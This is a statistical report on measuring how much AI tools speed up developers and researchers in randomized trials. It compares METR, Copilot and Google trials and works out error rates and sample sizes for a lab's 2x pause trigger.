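The standard error of the log speedup puts the trials on one scale, and for most of them it can be calculated from the published interval. In METR's early-2025 trial, tasks took between 1.02 and 1.39 times as long with AI. The natural logarithms of those numbers are 0.020 and 0.329, which are 0.310 apart before rounding. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.310/3.92, or 0.079. All three METR estimates are almost exactly in the middle of their intervals on the log scale, which suggests the conversion is sound. The Copilot trial's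 estimate is not near the middle of its published interval, so the table uses the recalculated interval and standard error.

| Trial | People | Work timed | Speedup factor | 95% interval | Log standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 70 finishers | One toy web server | 2.26x | about 1.3x to 4x | about 0.30 |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 | One logging service | 1.27x | 0.97x to 1.67x | 0.14 |
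| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 | 246 of the developers' own tasks | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x | 0.079 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | The developers' own tasks | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x | 0.14 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 47 | The developers' own tasks | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x | 0.063 |
| *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026 | 5 | 50 attempts to reproduce 20 papers | 2.11x | 1.62x to 2.75x | 0.092 |

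An average of these rows would not mean much, because the trials timed different people doing different tasks with different tools. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of 45 studies of AI coding assistants. They found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and judged that pooling effect sizes statistically was not feasible. Even for task time, they could usually compare only whether it went up or down.

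Wittig and colleagues' tally of positive and negative results shows why randomized trials deserve more weight than the rest of the literature. Of 167 results on productivity, 63% were positive, 10% negative, 23% neutral and the rest mixed. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. The positive share was 81% where researchers only described a tendency and 54% where they ran a statistical test. Wittig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, partly because some papers contributed several results, but the pattern is what we would expect if enthusiasm inflated the results that relied on perception or description.

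A pause trigger set at 2x could have been met in 2022, when one trial in the table reported a doubling. A lab that had agreed to stop when a randomized trial gave an estimate above 2x, and had used the toy web server as its task, would have stopped because of a tool that suggested a few lines of code at a time. Three years later, much better AI made experienced developers slower on their own projects, so the choice of task and people evidently mattered more to the result than three years of progress in AI. Both trials with estimates above 2x used short, self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, and even their intervals extend well below 2x.

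The three METR intervals all lie below 2x, and the highest upper end is 1.61x. If AI had doubled developers' speed on the tasks they submitted, METR's estimates would have been 3.4 standard errors too low for the returning developers and more than ten standard errors too low for the early-2025 group and the new developers. The trials were therefore precise enough to show that AI had not doubled people's speed on the work they measured, though developers who kept their most AI-friendly tasks out of the later trial may have sped up far more on those tasks.

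The number of participants is a poor guide to how precise a trial is. METR's early-2025 trial had 16 developers and the Google trial had 96, but METR's standard error was little more than half of Google's. Each METR developer completed about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, while each Google engineer did a single task under one condition.

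## Why the intervals are wide: task noise and differences between people

The result of a speedup trial depends partly on which tasks and which people happened to be in it, because some tasks turn out harder than they looked and some people gain more from AI than others. Giving each participant more tasks reduces the error from task difficulty but not the error from differences between people.

### The variance formula

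Suppose J people each do m tasks, half of them with AI. After allowing for how hard a task looked beforehand, its log time still varies at random with a standard deviation of σ, the task noise. One person's estimated log speedup is the difference between their average log times with and without AI, each taken over m/2 tasks. Each average has a variance of 2σ²/m, so the difference has a variance of 4σ²/m. Averaging over J people divides this by J.

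Let τ be the between-person spread, the standard deviation across people of the true log speedup. Even if a trial measured each person's speedup perfectly, the average of J people would differ by chance from the average of the wider group they came from, with a variance of τ²/J. Adding the two parts gives:

variance of the estimated log speedup = τ²/J + 4σ²/(Jm)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The task-noise part matches a formula for trials in schools from *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (Hunter, Miratrix and Porter, 2021), with students in place of tasks and schools in place of people.

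Only the task-noise part of the formula depends on m, the number of tasks per person. If one programmer did a thousand tasks, we would know almost exactly how much AI helps her but would learn nothing more about how much it helps her colleagues. The table applies the formula to a trial with 16 people and a task noise of 0.62, the value inferred from METR's data. A spread of 0.3 between people means that if AI makes the typical person 2x as fast, about two-thirds of people have a speedup between 1.5x and 2.7x. With a spread of 0.5, the range is 1.2x to 3.3x.

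| Tasks per person | Standard error, no spread | Standard error, spread of 0.3 | Standard error, spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.232 | 0.252 |
| 15 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.148 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.132 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

With a spread of 0.5 between people, raising the number of tasks per person from 15 to 50 more than triples the work but lowers the standard error only from 0.148 to 0.132. Dividing the original 240 tasks among 60 people, four each, would lower it to 0.103. But adding people also adds overhead. In METR's early-2025 trial, training, check-in calls and interviews took up to five hours per developer, so 60 people could need up to 300 hours of overhead for about 480 hours of work.

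### How noisy a single task is

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI in that trial with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The forecast is how long the developer expected the task to take without AI. β is the change in log time due to AI, and the estimate of 0.174 corresponds to tasks taking 19% longer.

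Without the forecasts, every difference in difficulty between tasks would count as noise. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so adjusting for them cannot bias the result. The forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. If the correlation is the same on the log scale, the forecasts account for 36% of the variance, and without them METR would have needed about 384 tasks instead of 246 to get the same precision.

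We can recover the task noise, σ, from the published interval. The standard error of a difference between averages of 136 and 110 tasks is σ × √(1/136 + 1/110), or 0.128σ. METR's standard error was 0.079, so σ is 0.079/0.128, or about 0.62 on the log scale, which is a factor of 1.9 in ordinary time. About a third of tasks that typically take two hours would therefore take less than 1.1 hours or more than 3.7. This estimate may be slightly high, because any differences in how much AI helped also add to the leftover variation.

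This estimate comes from experienced developers whom METR asked to break up any task longer than two hours. AI research could easily be less predictable, since an experiment may fail for unforeseen reasons. If the task noise were 1.0, the same 246 tasks would give a standard error of 0.13.

In *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), the statistician Ben Recht objects to METR's error bars because the developers chose the order of their tasks, so practice or fatigue could link the time on one task to the time on the next. Fifteen linked tasks give less information than 15 independent ones. Becker and colleagues also calculated standard errors that allow for links among a developer's tasks, and the results were similar, so the links probably added little noise.

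### How much people differ

Recht also objects that the regression assumes everyone gets the same speedup. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching exercise using METR's data, Reinhart (2025) asks students whether a model should let the effect of AI vary by developer. If the effect does vary, random assignment still makes the estimate a valid average, but the standard error depends on whether that average is for those 16 developers or for developers like them.

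If the 16 developers were a random sample from a larger group, a between-person spread of 0.3 would raise METR's standard error from 0.079 to 0.11, and a spread of 0.5 would raise it to 0.15. METR's interval for the change in task time, originally 2% to 39% longer, would run from 4% shorter to 47% longer in the first case and from 11% shorter to 59% longer in the second. The slowdown would no longer be statistically significant in either case, but both intervals would still exclude a doubling of speed.

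We can't tell from METR's data which spread is right, because each developer's result is so noisy. With 15 tasks and a task noise of 0.62, the standard error of one developer's log speedup is 2 × 0.62/√15, or 0.32. If AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, chance would make some look faster, and we would expect only about 71% to appear slower. With a true spread of 0.3, we would expect about 65%, and with 0.5 about 62%. Becker and colleagues found 75%, or 12 of the 16. The difference between 71% and 62% is less than two developers out of 16, well within the range of chance.

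A better method is to subtract the variance due to task noise from the variance of the individual estimates. With 15 tasks per person, the task-noise variance is 0.32², or 0.10. If the variance of the estimates were 0.19, the remaining 0.09 would imply a between-person spread of 0.3. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) warns that the subtraction is reliable only if each group's units are a random sample. Developers choose which tasks to submit, so the subtraction might remove too much and hide real differences. Even if the method worked perfectly, a trial with 16 people and 15 tasks each would detect a true spread of 0.3 only about 58% of the time at the usual 5% significance level (this reference's calculation).

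TFD analyzed METR's late-2025 trial with a mixed model, which estimates the average effect and the differences between developers together. The model pulls each developer's estimate toward the average, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. The estimated speedup was 7% on average and 25% for the fastest developer.

The raw estimates would probably have been much more extreme. The 57 developers did about 14 tasks each. If AI had helped all of them by exactly 7%, and task noise was the same as in the earlier trial, the luckiest developer would typically have appeared about 2.3x as fast with AI. A lab that looked for individual employees with speedups above 2x would nearly always find one in a group that size, even if the tool barely helped anybody.

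The 7% and 25% imply a between-person spread of very roughly 0.15 to 0.2, assuming that people's true speedups follow a bell curve on the log scale. This estimate relies heavily on one developer and describes only the people who took part. METR thinks the trial probably missed the most active adopters of AI, so the spread among all developers is likely larger.

Other research suggests that AI helps some people more than others. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in the 4,867-developer Copilot trial, the gains were mostly among junior staff, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. Wittig and colleagues cite five studies in which juniors seemed to benefit more. Results for seniors were mixed. Some studies found smaller gains, no significant effect or a decline, and one found that only experienced developers benefited. The studies rarely allowed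 for the same background factors. Fifteen of them considered 44 factors in total, 21 of which appeared in only one paper. The finding that juniors benefit more seems fairly well supported, but these studies don't show how much the benefit varies among AI researchers.

### Giving AI to only half the people

Trials like METR's avoid one large source of error, differences in people's ordinary working speeds, by comparing each person with themselves. In a between-person design, the tool looks better than it is if the AI group happens to include more fast workers.

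Suppose people's log working times vary with a standard deviation of ω before AI has any effect. The variance of the estimate is then:

4ω²/J + 2τ²/J + 4σ²/(Jm)

The task-noise part of the variance is the same as in the within-person design. The part from differences in AI's effect across people doubles, because only half the participants use AI, and differences in people's working speed add a third part. With 16 people, 15 tasks each, and both ω and τ equal to 0.3, the standard error is 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the within-person design. The between-person trial would need about 53 people to match that.

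Google's trial compared engineers who used AI with engineers who did not, and it would have needed about 300 engineers instead of 96 to match METR's standard error of 0.079. METR considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI in future trials, because developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. It noted that this design has lower power and would make it even harder to recruit a representative group.

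### Are the participants a sample?

Becker and colleagues deliberately left differences between developers out of their main interval. They explain in a footnote that they did not recruit developers at random and that they assigned AI task by task, a situation in which statisticians do not necessarily recommend grouping the errors by developer. They add that grouping is appropriate if the developers are treated as a random sample. They also tried a two-stage bootstrap, which imitates running the trial again with different people by repeatedly drawing developers at random from the 16, drawing tasks from each chosen developer, and recalculating the result. This gave a somewhat wider interval.

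The econometricians Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that the data alone cannot settle whether to cluster standard errors by group, because the answer depends on how researchers chose the participants and assigned the treatment. They simulated a population of 100 groups in which a treatment helped half the groups and harmed the other half. The ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. The smaller figure was right, because all 100 groups were in the sample and a repeat of the study would include the same ones. If the groups had been a small sample from thousands, a repeat would have included different groups, and the ordinary standard error would have been far too small.

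Both sides of the METR dispute are therefore right, but about different questions. The narrow interval describes how AI affected those 16 people on work like the tasks they submitted. A pause trigger usually concerns a larger group, so the wider interval is normally the relevant one. But if the trigger concerns only a small team inside a lab and everyone on it takes part, the between-person variance disappears. If a randomly chosen half of the team takes part, this variance is half as large as the formula gives.

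Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty in applying a trial of outside volunteers to a lab's staff, because the lab's projects and tools are different too. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to account for this by assuming that the effect of AI varies from study to study as much as effects do in other fields. Using the variation among economics trials, it finds that METR's result is compatible with an average effect anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, or a speedup of about 2.2x to 0.34x. Using medical trials gives a much narrower range, from 29% less time to 70% more. It is impossible to estimate from a single study how much studies differ, so the width of these ranges depends almost entirely on which field's trials are used for comparison.

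Programming studies also suggest that AI's effect varies widely from study to study. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 16 estimates and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with a between-study variance of 0.22. The between-study standard deviation is therefore 0.47, which is larger than the average gain. If the true effects are normally distributed, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings. These figures use a different scale from the log speedup, so they can't be put into the formula above, but they are a good reason for a lab to run the trial on its own staff.

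### Mean, median and the heaviest users

When AI speeds up some people more than others, "the speedup" can mean several things. Suppose AI makes nine researchers on a team of ten 1.5x as fast and the tenth 10x as fast. The median speedup is 1.5x, and a trial that averages log speedups would give 1.8x. If all ten keep working full weeks, the team's total output rises to 2.35 times what it was, because the tenth researcher now does as much as ten people did. A trigger set at 2x would fire on total output but not on the other two measures.

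Calculations that convert researcher speedup into AI progress use total research labor, so the relevant figure is the increase in the team's total output. This is the average of individual speedups, weighted by how much research each person did before AI. If the tenth researcher had been doing a third of the team's work, total output would have risen 4.3x. If instead the junior members gained most and the senior ones did most of the important work, the team would gain less than the simple average.

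Adding up output in this way assumes that people can work independently. If every experiment needs approval from a senior researcher who is no faster than before, the others will spend more of their time waiting, and the senior researcher's speedup matters more than the average speedup.

When speedups follow a bell curve on the log scale, the difference between the mean and the median is modest. If the median is 2x, the mean is 2.1x with a spread of 0.3 and 2.3x with a spread of 0.5. The difference becomes large only when a few people gain far more than everyone else.

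The number of tasks each person submits also affects the result. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) distinguishes an average over individual participants from an average over the groups they belong to. Here, tasks correspond to participants and developers to groups. In METR's early-2025 trial, one developer completed 28 tasks and another completed 2. The regression gives each task equal weight, so the first developer had roughly 14 times as much influence as the second. This makes sense if the number of tasks reflects how much each person contributes to research, but in a trial it may reflect only how much spare time they had.

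Trials are least informative about the heaviest AI users, who could account for a large part of a lab's acceleration. Becker and colleagues initially counted one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours before the study. Adding that developer's tasks reduced the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero.

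Measuring one heavy user's speedup to within about 20% either way would take roughly 150 tasks, given a task noise of 0.62. At METR's average of two hours per task, that is 300 hours of work, half of it without AI.

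## How often a trial would miss a real doubling or report a false one

A trial produces an estimate with a 95% interval, so someone has to decide in advance which results will count as a doubling. The rule "Pause if AI has doubled our researchers' speed" can be applied to those results in at least four different ways. In a small trial, the choice between them often matters more than doubling the number of participants.

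### Four ways to read the same result

The any-effect rule fires if the 95% interval is entirely above 1x. This is the usual test for a statistically significant speedup, and a lab would be following it if it paused because a trial "found that AI speeds up research". The best-estimate rule fires if the estimate is above 2x, however wide the interval. The confident rule fires only if the whole interval is above 2x, and the cannot-rule-out rule fires if any part of it is above 2x.

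Suppose a trial with a standard error of 0.15 estimates a speedup of 1.8x, with an interval from 1.34x to 2.42x. The any-effect rule fires because 1.34x is above 1x, and the cannot-rule-out rule fires because 2.42x is above 2x. The other two rules do not fire. Four labs that had each promised to pause at a doubling could therefore split evenly on whether to pause after this result, if each used a different rule.

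Each rule comes down to a cutoff for the estimate. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate on the log scale, so the any-effect rule fires when the estimated log speedup is more than 1.96 standard errors above 0. The best-estimate cutoff is 0.693, the log of 2. The confident rule's cutoff is 1.96 standard errors above 0.693, and the cannot-rule-out rule's is 1.96 standard errors below it. If chance errors follow a bell curve, then:

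chance of firing = Φ((true log speedup − cutoff) / standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) uses the same formula for power, plus a term for significant results in the wrong direction. That term is tiny in the cases below.

### Two example trials

The error rates in this section are this reference's own calculations for two invented trials. They assume that neither trial is biased, so chance is the only source of error.

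In trial A, 16 people do 15 tasks each and may use AI on half of them. With the task noise inferred from METR's data and a between-person spread of 0.5, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.15.

In trial B, 30 people do one task each, 15 with AI and 15 without. Suppose the logarithms of their times have a standard deviation of 0.9 within each group. The standard error is then 0.9 × √(1/15 + 1/15), or 0.33. The value of 0.9 is a guess, but it lies between the spreads implied by the standard errors of the real one-task trials, which are about 0.7 for Google's engineers and about 1.25 for the freelancers who tested Copilot. At two hours a task, trial B takes 60 hours of work, compared with 480 for trial A. METR lists fixed-task experiments, in which developers do a set task with or without AI, among the designs it might use next.

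The any-effect rule in trial A, with a true speedup of 1.5x, shows how the figures in the tables are calculated. The standard error is 0.15, so the interval extends 1.96 × 0.15, or 0.294, either side of the estimated log speedup. The rule fires when the whole interval is above 1x, which happens when the estimated log speedup is more than 0.294, a speedup of 1.34x. The true log speedup is 0.405, which is 0.111, or 0.74 standard errors, above that cutoff. About 77% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.74 standard errors above its mean, so the rule fires 77% of the time. These are all false alarms because the true speedup is below 2x.

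### Trial A: 16 people with 15 tasks each

The last four columns show how often each rule fires at each true speedup. At 1x and 1.5x, every firing is a false alarm. At 2x and 3x, the miss rate is 100% minus the figure shown.

| Rule | Fires if the estimate is above | True 1x | True 1.5x | True 2x | True 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-effect | 1.34x | 2.5% | 77% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Best-estimate | 2x | 0% | 3% | 50% | 99.7% |
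| Confident | 2.68x | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 77% |
| Cannot-rule-out | 1.49x | 0.4% | 52% | 97.5% | 100% |

Trial A can easily distinguish a doubling from no effect. A 2x speedup is 4.6 standard errors from 1x, so a tool with no effect would produce an estimate above 2x only about twice in a million trials. The trial is much worse at distinguishing 2x from nearby values. Under the best-estimate rule, it would give a false alarm 24% of the time if the true speedup were 1.8x, and it would miss a true speedup of 2.2x in 26% of trials.

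If the true speedup is exactly 2x, the best-estimate rule misses it half the time at any trial size, because the estimate is as likely to land below the 2x cutoff as above it. A larger trial does narrow the range of true speedups for which mistakes are common. The rule is wrong more than 5% of the time for true speedups between 1.56x and 2.56x in trial A, and between 1.16x and 3.44x in trial B.

Missing a real doubling matters less if the trigger is set below the dangerous level, as in Davidson's proposal. If a lab regarded a 3x researcher speedup as dangerous and used the best-estimate rule at 2x, trial A would miss a true 3x speedup only 0.3% of the time, and trial B 11%.

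A lab that wants to catch a true 2x speedup 95% of the time could lower the cutoff instead. Trial A would need a cutoff of 1.56x, and would then give a false alarm 39% of the time if the true speedup were 1.5x. Trial B would need a cutoff of 1.16x, and would give a false alarm 78% of the time if the true speedup were 1.5x and 32% of the time if the tool had no effect.

The any-effect rule is a poor trigger for a doubling because it tests only whether AI helps at all, so a more precise trial sets it off more often at speedups below 2x. When the true speedup is 1.5x, the rule fires 23% of the time in trial B and 77% of the time in trial A. In a large enough trial, it would fire almost every time for a true speedup of 1.05x.

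### Trial B: 30 people with one task each

| Rule | Fires if the estimate is above | True 1x | True 1.5x | True 2x | True 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-effect | 1.91x | 2.5% | 23% | 56% | 91% |
| Best-estimate | 2x | 2% | 19% | 50% | 89% |
| Confident | 3.82x | 0% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Cannot-rule-out | 1.05x | 44% | 86% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

In trial B, the any-effect and best-estimate rules happen to give almost the same results because of the trial's size. The interval lies entirely above 1x only when the estimate is at least 1.91x, which is close to the 2x that the best-estimate rule requires.

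The cannot-rule-out rule is nearly useless in trial B. It fires 44% of the time when AI has no effect, because the interval reaches 2x whenever the estimated speedup is above 1.05x, so a lab using the rule would in practice pause whenever the AI group was even slightly faster. In trial A, the rule fires only 0.4% of the time when AI has no effect, but it still fires about half the time when the true speedup is 1.5x.

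The confident rule, by contrast, often misses real speedups above 2x. Trial B would miss a true 3x speedup 77% of the time. Gelman and Carlin note that 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. The same arithmetic applies to a threshold of 2x, so for the confident rule to fire 80% of the time, the true speedup would have to be about 3x in trial A and 5x in trial B. A developer that promised to pause only once a small trial had proved a doubling could therefore go well past 2x without having to pause.

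Some percentages appear twice in each table. The any-effect rule at a true 1.5x and the confident rule at a true 3x have the same chance of firing because in both cases the true speedup is 1.5 times the value the interval has to exceed, which is 1x for the any-effect rule and 2x for the confident rule.

Using a multiplier of 1.96 slightly overstates how often both trials would detect an effect, because small trials need a larger multiplier, as in the eight-task example. With 15 degrees of freedom for trial A and 28 for trial B, the any-effect rule's chance of detecting an effect falls from 77% to about 71% at a true 1.5x in trial A, and from 56% to about 53% at a true 2x in trial B. These drops don't change any of the conclusions.

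### How many alarms are false

The tables give the chance of an alarm for a given true speedup. After an alarm, a lab needs to know how likely the speedup is to be real, which also depends on what was plausible before the trial.

Suppose a lab thinks a true speedup of 1.5x is nine times as likely as one of 3x, and ignores other possibilities. Of 1,000 such labs, 900 would have a true speedup of 1.5x and 100 would have 3x. If they all ran trial B with the best-estimate rule, about 173 of the 900 and 89 of the 100 would get an alarm. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, even though the false alarm rate at 1.5x is only 19%. With trial A, there would be about 25 false alarms and 100 real ones, so a fifth would be false.

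If a 3x speedup were already as likely as a 1.5x one, only about 18% of trial B's alarms and 3% of trial A's would be false. A small trial is therefore a better trigger when it confirms other signs of acceleration than when it is the only sign.

### The rules applied to real trials

The rules also give different results when applied to published trials. The Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues and the trial in which data scientists reproduced published papers both gave estimates just above 2x, with intervals that include 2x but not 1x. Every rule except the confident rule would have fired in both cases.

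In the non-randomized phase of their experiment, Borg and colleagues estimated that habitual AI users finished 55.9% sooner with AI, a speedup of about 2.3x. The 95% interval ran from 31% to 77% less time, or about 1.4x to 4.4x. The pattern is the same as in the other two trials, although this interval is Bayesian.

None of METR's three results would have triggered any of the four rules. Even the cannot-rule-out rule requires an interval that reaches 2x, and all three end below it. But METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably lower bounds. An interval accounts only for chance, so the cannot-rule-out rule is less cautious than its name implies when a trial is biased downward.

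### When a trial finds no significant speedup

A lab might treat a trial that finds "no significant speedup" as permission to carry on. The more likely the trial was to detect a real doubling, the more reassuring that result is.

If AI had truly doubled people's speed, trial B would fail to find a significant speedup 44% of the time. If AI had no effect, it would fail to find one 97.5% of the time. A null result is only 2.2 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling, so someone who began with even odds between the two should still put the chance of a doubling at 31% after seeing one. Trial A would fail to find a significant speedup 0.4% of the time if AI had doubled speed and 97.5% of the time if it had no effect, so a null result there should lower the same person's estimate to about 0.4%.

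The interval is more useful than whether the result is significant. An estimate of 1.3x in trial B would not be significant, but its interval would run from 0.68x to 2.5x. A press release could accurately report no significant effect even though the data were compatible with AI making people two and a half times as fast.

According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without AI on a task that involved learning. It found no significant gain in completion time, and the developers with AI then scored 17% lower on a test they took without it. If log times on the task had a standard deviation of 0.9, as in trial B, the standard error would be about 0.25. A trial of that size would find a significant speedup 79% of the time if the true speedup were 2x, but only 37% of the time if it were 1.5x. The null result would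 then be fairly good evidence against a doubling on that task, but poor evidence against a 1.5x speedup.

In the randomized phase of their experiment, Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI was quicker for someone else to extend. They had calculated that they needed 128 participants for 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Of the 449 people who signed up for the whole experiment, 151 completed their tasks, and only 75 of those were in the randomized phase. This cut the power to detect that difference to about 57%, and left 80% power only for differences of about 0.66 standard deviations or more. They therefore treated their results as evidence against large effects, not as evidence that there was no effect.

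Effect sizes given in standard deviations are easier to relate to a trigger when converted to speedups. If log times have a standard deviation of 0.9, a difference of half a standard deviation is 0.45 on the log scale, or a 1.57x speedup. A doubling of speed is 0.77 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call half a standard deviation a "medium" effect and 0.8 a "large" one, so a doubling on a noisy one-task trial would fall just short of "large".

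### Why small trials exaggerate

A significant result from a small trial usually overstates the effect, even if nobody has made a mistake. Trial B can produce a significant speedup only if its estimate is above 1.91x. If the true speedup is 1.5x, only 23% of such trials will reach that threshold, and they will do so because chance raised their estimates. Those estimates average about 2.3x, and more than four in five are above 2x. A lab that got a significant result from trial B would therefore probably report a doubling when the true speedup was 1.5x.

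The table shows what would happen for other true speedups. The averages are taken on the log scale and converted back.

| True speedup | Trial A: chance of a significant speedup | Trial A: average significant estimate | Trial B: chance of a significant speedup | Trial B: average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2.5% | 1.4x | 2.5% | 2.2x |
| 1.2x | 23% | 1.5x | 8% | 2.2x |
| 1.5x | 77% | 1.6x | 23% | 2.3x |
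| 2x | 99.6% | 2.0x | 56% | 2.5x |
| 3x | 100% | 3.0x | 91% | 3.2x |

In trial B, the average significant estimate is between 2.2x and 2.5x whether the true speedup is 1x, 1.2x, 1.5x or 2x. A lab can therefore learn very little from the size of a significant estimate about which of these speedups is the true one. In trial A, significant estimates are close to the true speedup when it is 1.5x or more.

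Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but they find that it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Trial B has 23% power to detect a true 1.5x effect, and its exaggeration ratio on the log scale is 2.1.

In one of Gelman and Carlin's examples, a study of women's voting preferences had reported a difference of 17 percentage points between stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They argued from polling data that a true difference of 2 points was at the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had only 6% power, and a significant result would on average be 9.7 times too large and would have the wrong sign 24% of the time. Sign errors are a smaller worry for speedup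 trials. If the true speedup were 1.5x, only about 0.3% of trial B's significant results would point to a slowdown, and at a true 1.2x about 7% would.

Exaggeration can also mislead a lab that uses a small pilot trial to plan a larger one. Suppose trial B gives a significant estimate of 2.3x when the true effect is 1.5x. If the lab calculates power using that estimate, it will conclude that a trial the size of trial B has 71% power, when it has 23%. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the study and considering a range of plausible values.

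Trial B's estimate of the log speedup would be right on average if a lab ran the trial once and published the result whatever it was. The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results. This happens when a lab uses the any-effect rule and then quotes the estimate to show how large the speedup is, or when several labs run trials and only the striking results become public.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote of Type S and M error calculations, "I would not typically use these tools directly myself", because they summarize data by whether a result is significant, which he thinks is a bad way to do it. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised, since the original article had urged researchers to do these calculations both before and after collecting data. The disagreement is mostly about how scientists should report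 evidence in general. A pause trigger that depends on significance already sorts results in the way Gelman dislikes, so the calculations describe what would happen when a lab used it.

A stricter significance level would reduce false alarms but increase exaggeration. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the level for novel causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81, so an estimated speedup in trial B would have to exceed 2.5x to be significant. If the true speedup were 1.5x, the any-effect rule would fire in trial B only 6% of the time instead of 23%, but the significant estimates would average 2.9x. For a true doubling, the rule would fire only 24% of the time in trial B but still 96% in trial A. The guidelines also recommend emphasizing effect sizes and intervals, which protects against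 exaggeration better than the stricter level does.

The same calculation applies to Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial. Its standard error was about 0.30, so only an estimated speedup above 1.8x would have been significant. Suppose the true speedup was 1.27x, which is what Google found with different tools and a more realistic task. A trial like Peng and colleagues' would then have had 12% power, and significant estimates from such trials would have averaged 2.1x, close to the 2.26x they reported.

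Luck alone is still unlikely to explain the result. An estimate of 2.26x or more would have occurred only about 3% of the time if the true speedup had been 1.27x, and about one time in eight if it had been 1.6x. Copilot probably helped a good deal with the toy web server, but perhaps by less than a doubling.

METR's early-2025 slowdown may be exaggerated too. With a standard error of 0.079, the trial's estimate had to show tasks taking at least 17% longer with AI for the slowdown to be significant, and it showed 19%. If the true slowdown had been 5%, a trial like this would have found a significant slowdown about 9% of the time, and those significant estimates would have averaged 21%. Readers who noticed the trial because its result was significant should therefore expect the true slowdown to be somewhat smaller than 19%. This doesn't weaken the trial's evidence against a doubling.

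## How many participants a trigger would need, for one test and for repeated tests

No trial of a practical size can tell a true speedup of 1.99x from one of 2x, so to work out a sample size, a lab has to choose a lower speedup at which the trigger should rarely fire and a higher one at which it usually should. Between them, the trigger may or may not fire. The further apart the two speedups are, the fewer people the trial needs. The sample sizes, costs and error rates below are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

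### From two speedups to a number of people

Suppose a lab will accept a false alarm in 5% of trials when the true speedup is 1.5x, and wants to catch a true 2x in 80% of trials. It will pause if the estimate is above some cutoff. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard errors above the log of 1.5. For 80% power, it also has to be 0.842 standard errors below the log of 2. Both conditions hold if the gap between the two logs is 2.487 standard errors:

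standard error needed = log(higher speedup / lower speedup) / 2.487

The log of 2/1.5 is 0.288, so the trial needs a standard error of 0.116, and the cutoff is an estimate of 1.81x.

The square of the standard error is the variance that each person contributes, divided by the number of people. Rearranging gives the sample size:

people needed = (2.487 / log(higher speedup / lower speedup))² × variance per person

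For 1.5x against 2x, the squared term is 74.7, and the number of people needed is 74.7 times the variance per person. In a within-person trial, that variance is τ² + 4σ²/m. With a between-person spread (τ) of 0.5, task noise (σ) of 0.62 and 15 tasks each (m), the variance is 0.35 and the trial needs 27 people. In a trial like the invented trial B, where each person does one task and log times have a standard deviation of 0.9, the variance is 4 × 0.81, or 3.24, and the trial needs about 242 people.

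| Should rarely fire at | Should usually fire at | One task each | 15 tasks each, spread 0.3 | 15 tasks each, spread 0.5 | 15 tasks each, spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2x | 242 | 15 | 27 | 83 |
| 1.75x | 2x | 1,124 | 67 | 123 | 383 |
| 3x | 6x | 42 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The 15-task figures are about two people too low, because small trials need slightly larger multipliers than 1.645 and 0.842.

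Moving the lower speedup from 1.5x to 1.75x cuts its gap from 2x on the log scale by a little more than half, which makes the trial about 4.6 times as large. A lab therefore needs hundreds of participants if it wants a trigger within a small margin of 2x, but only a few dozen if it accepts a wide grey area.

The between-person spread matters almost as much, and nobody knows its value. TFD's analysis of METR's late-2025 data implies a spread of very roughly 0.15 to 0.2, at which a trial with 11 people could distinguish a 1.5x speedup from a 2x one. But AI barely helped most of those developers, and speedups can vary more between people when AI helps a lot. In the earlier example of a team where nine researchers become 1.5x as fast and the tenth 10x, the spread is 0.57. With a spread of 1.0 and a typical speedup of 2x, about two-thirds of people would be between 0.7x and 5.4x. A lab planning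 its first trial could reasonably assume 0.5, then recruit more people if the early results look more varied.

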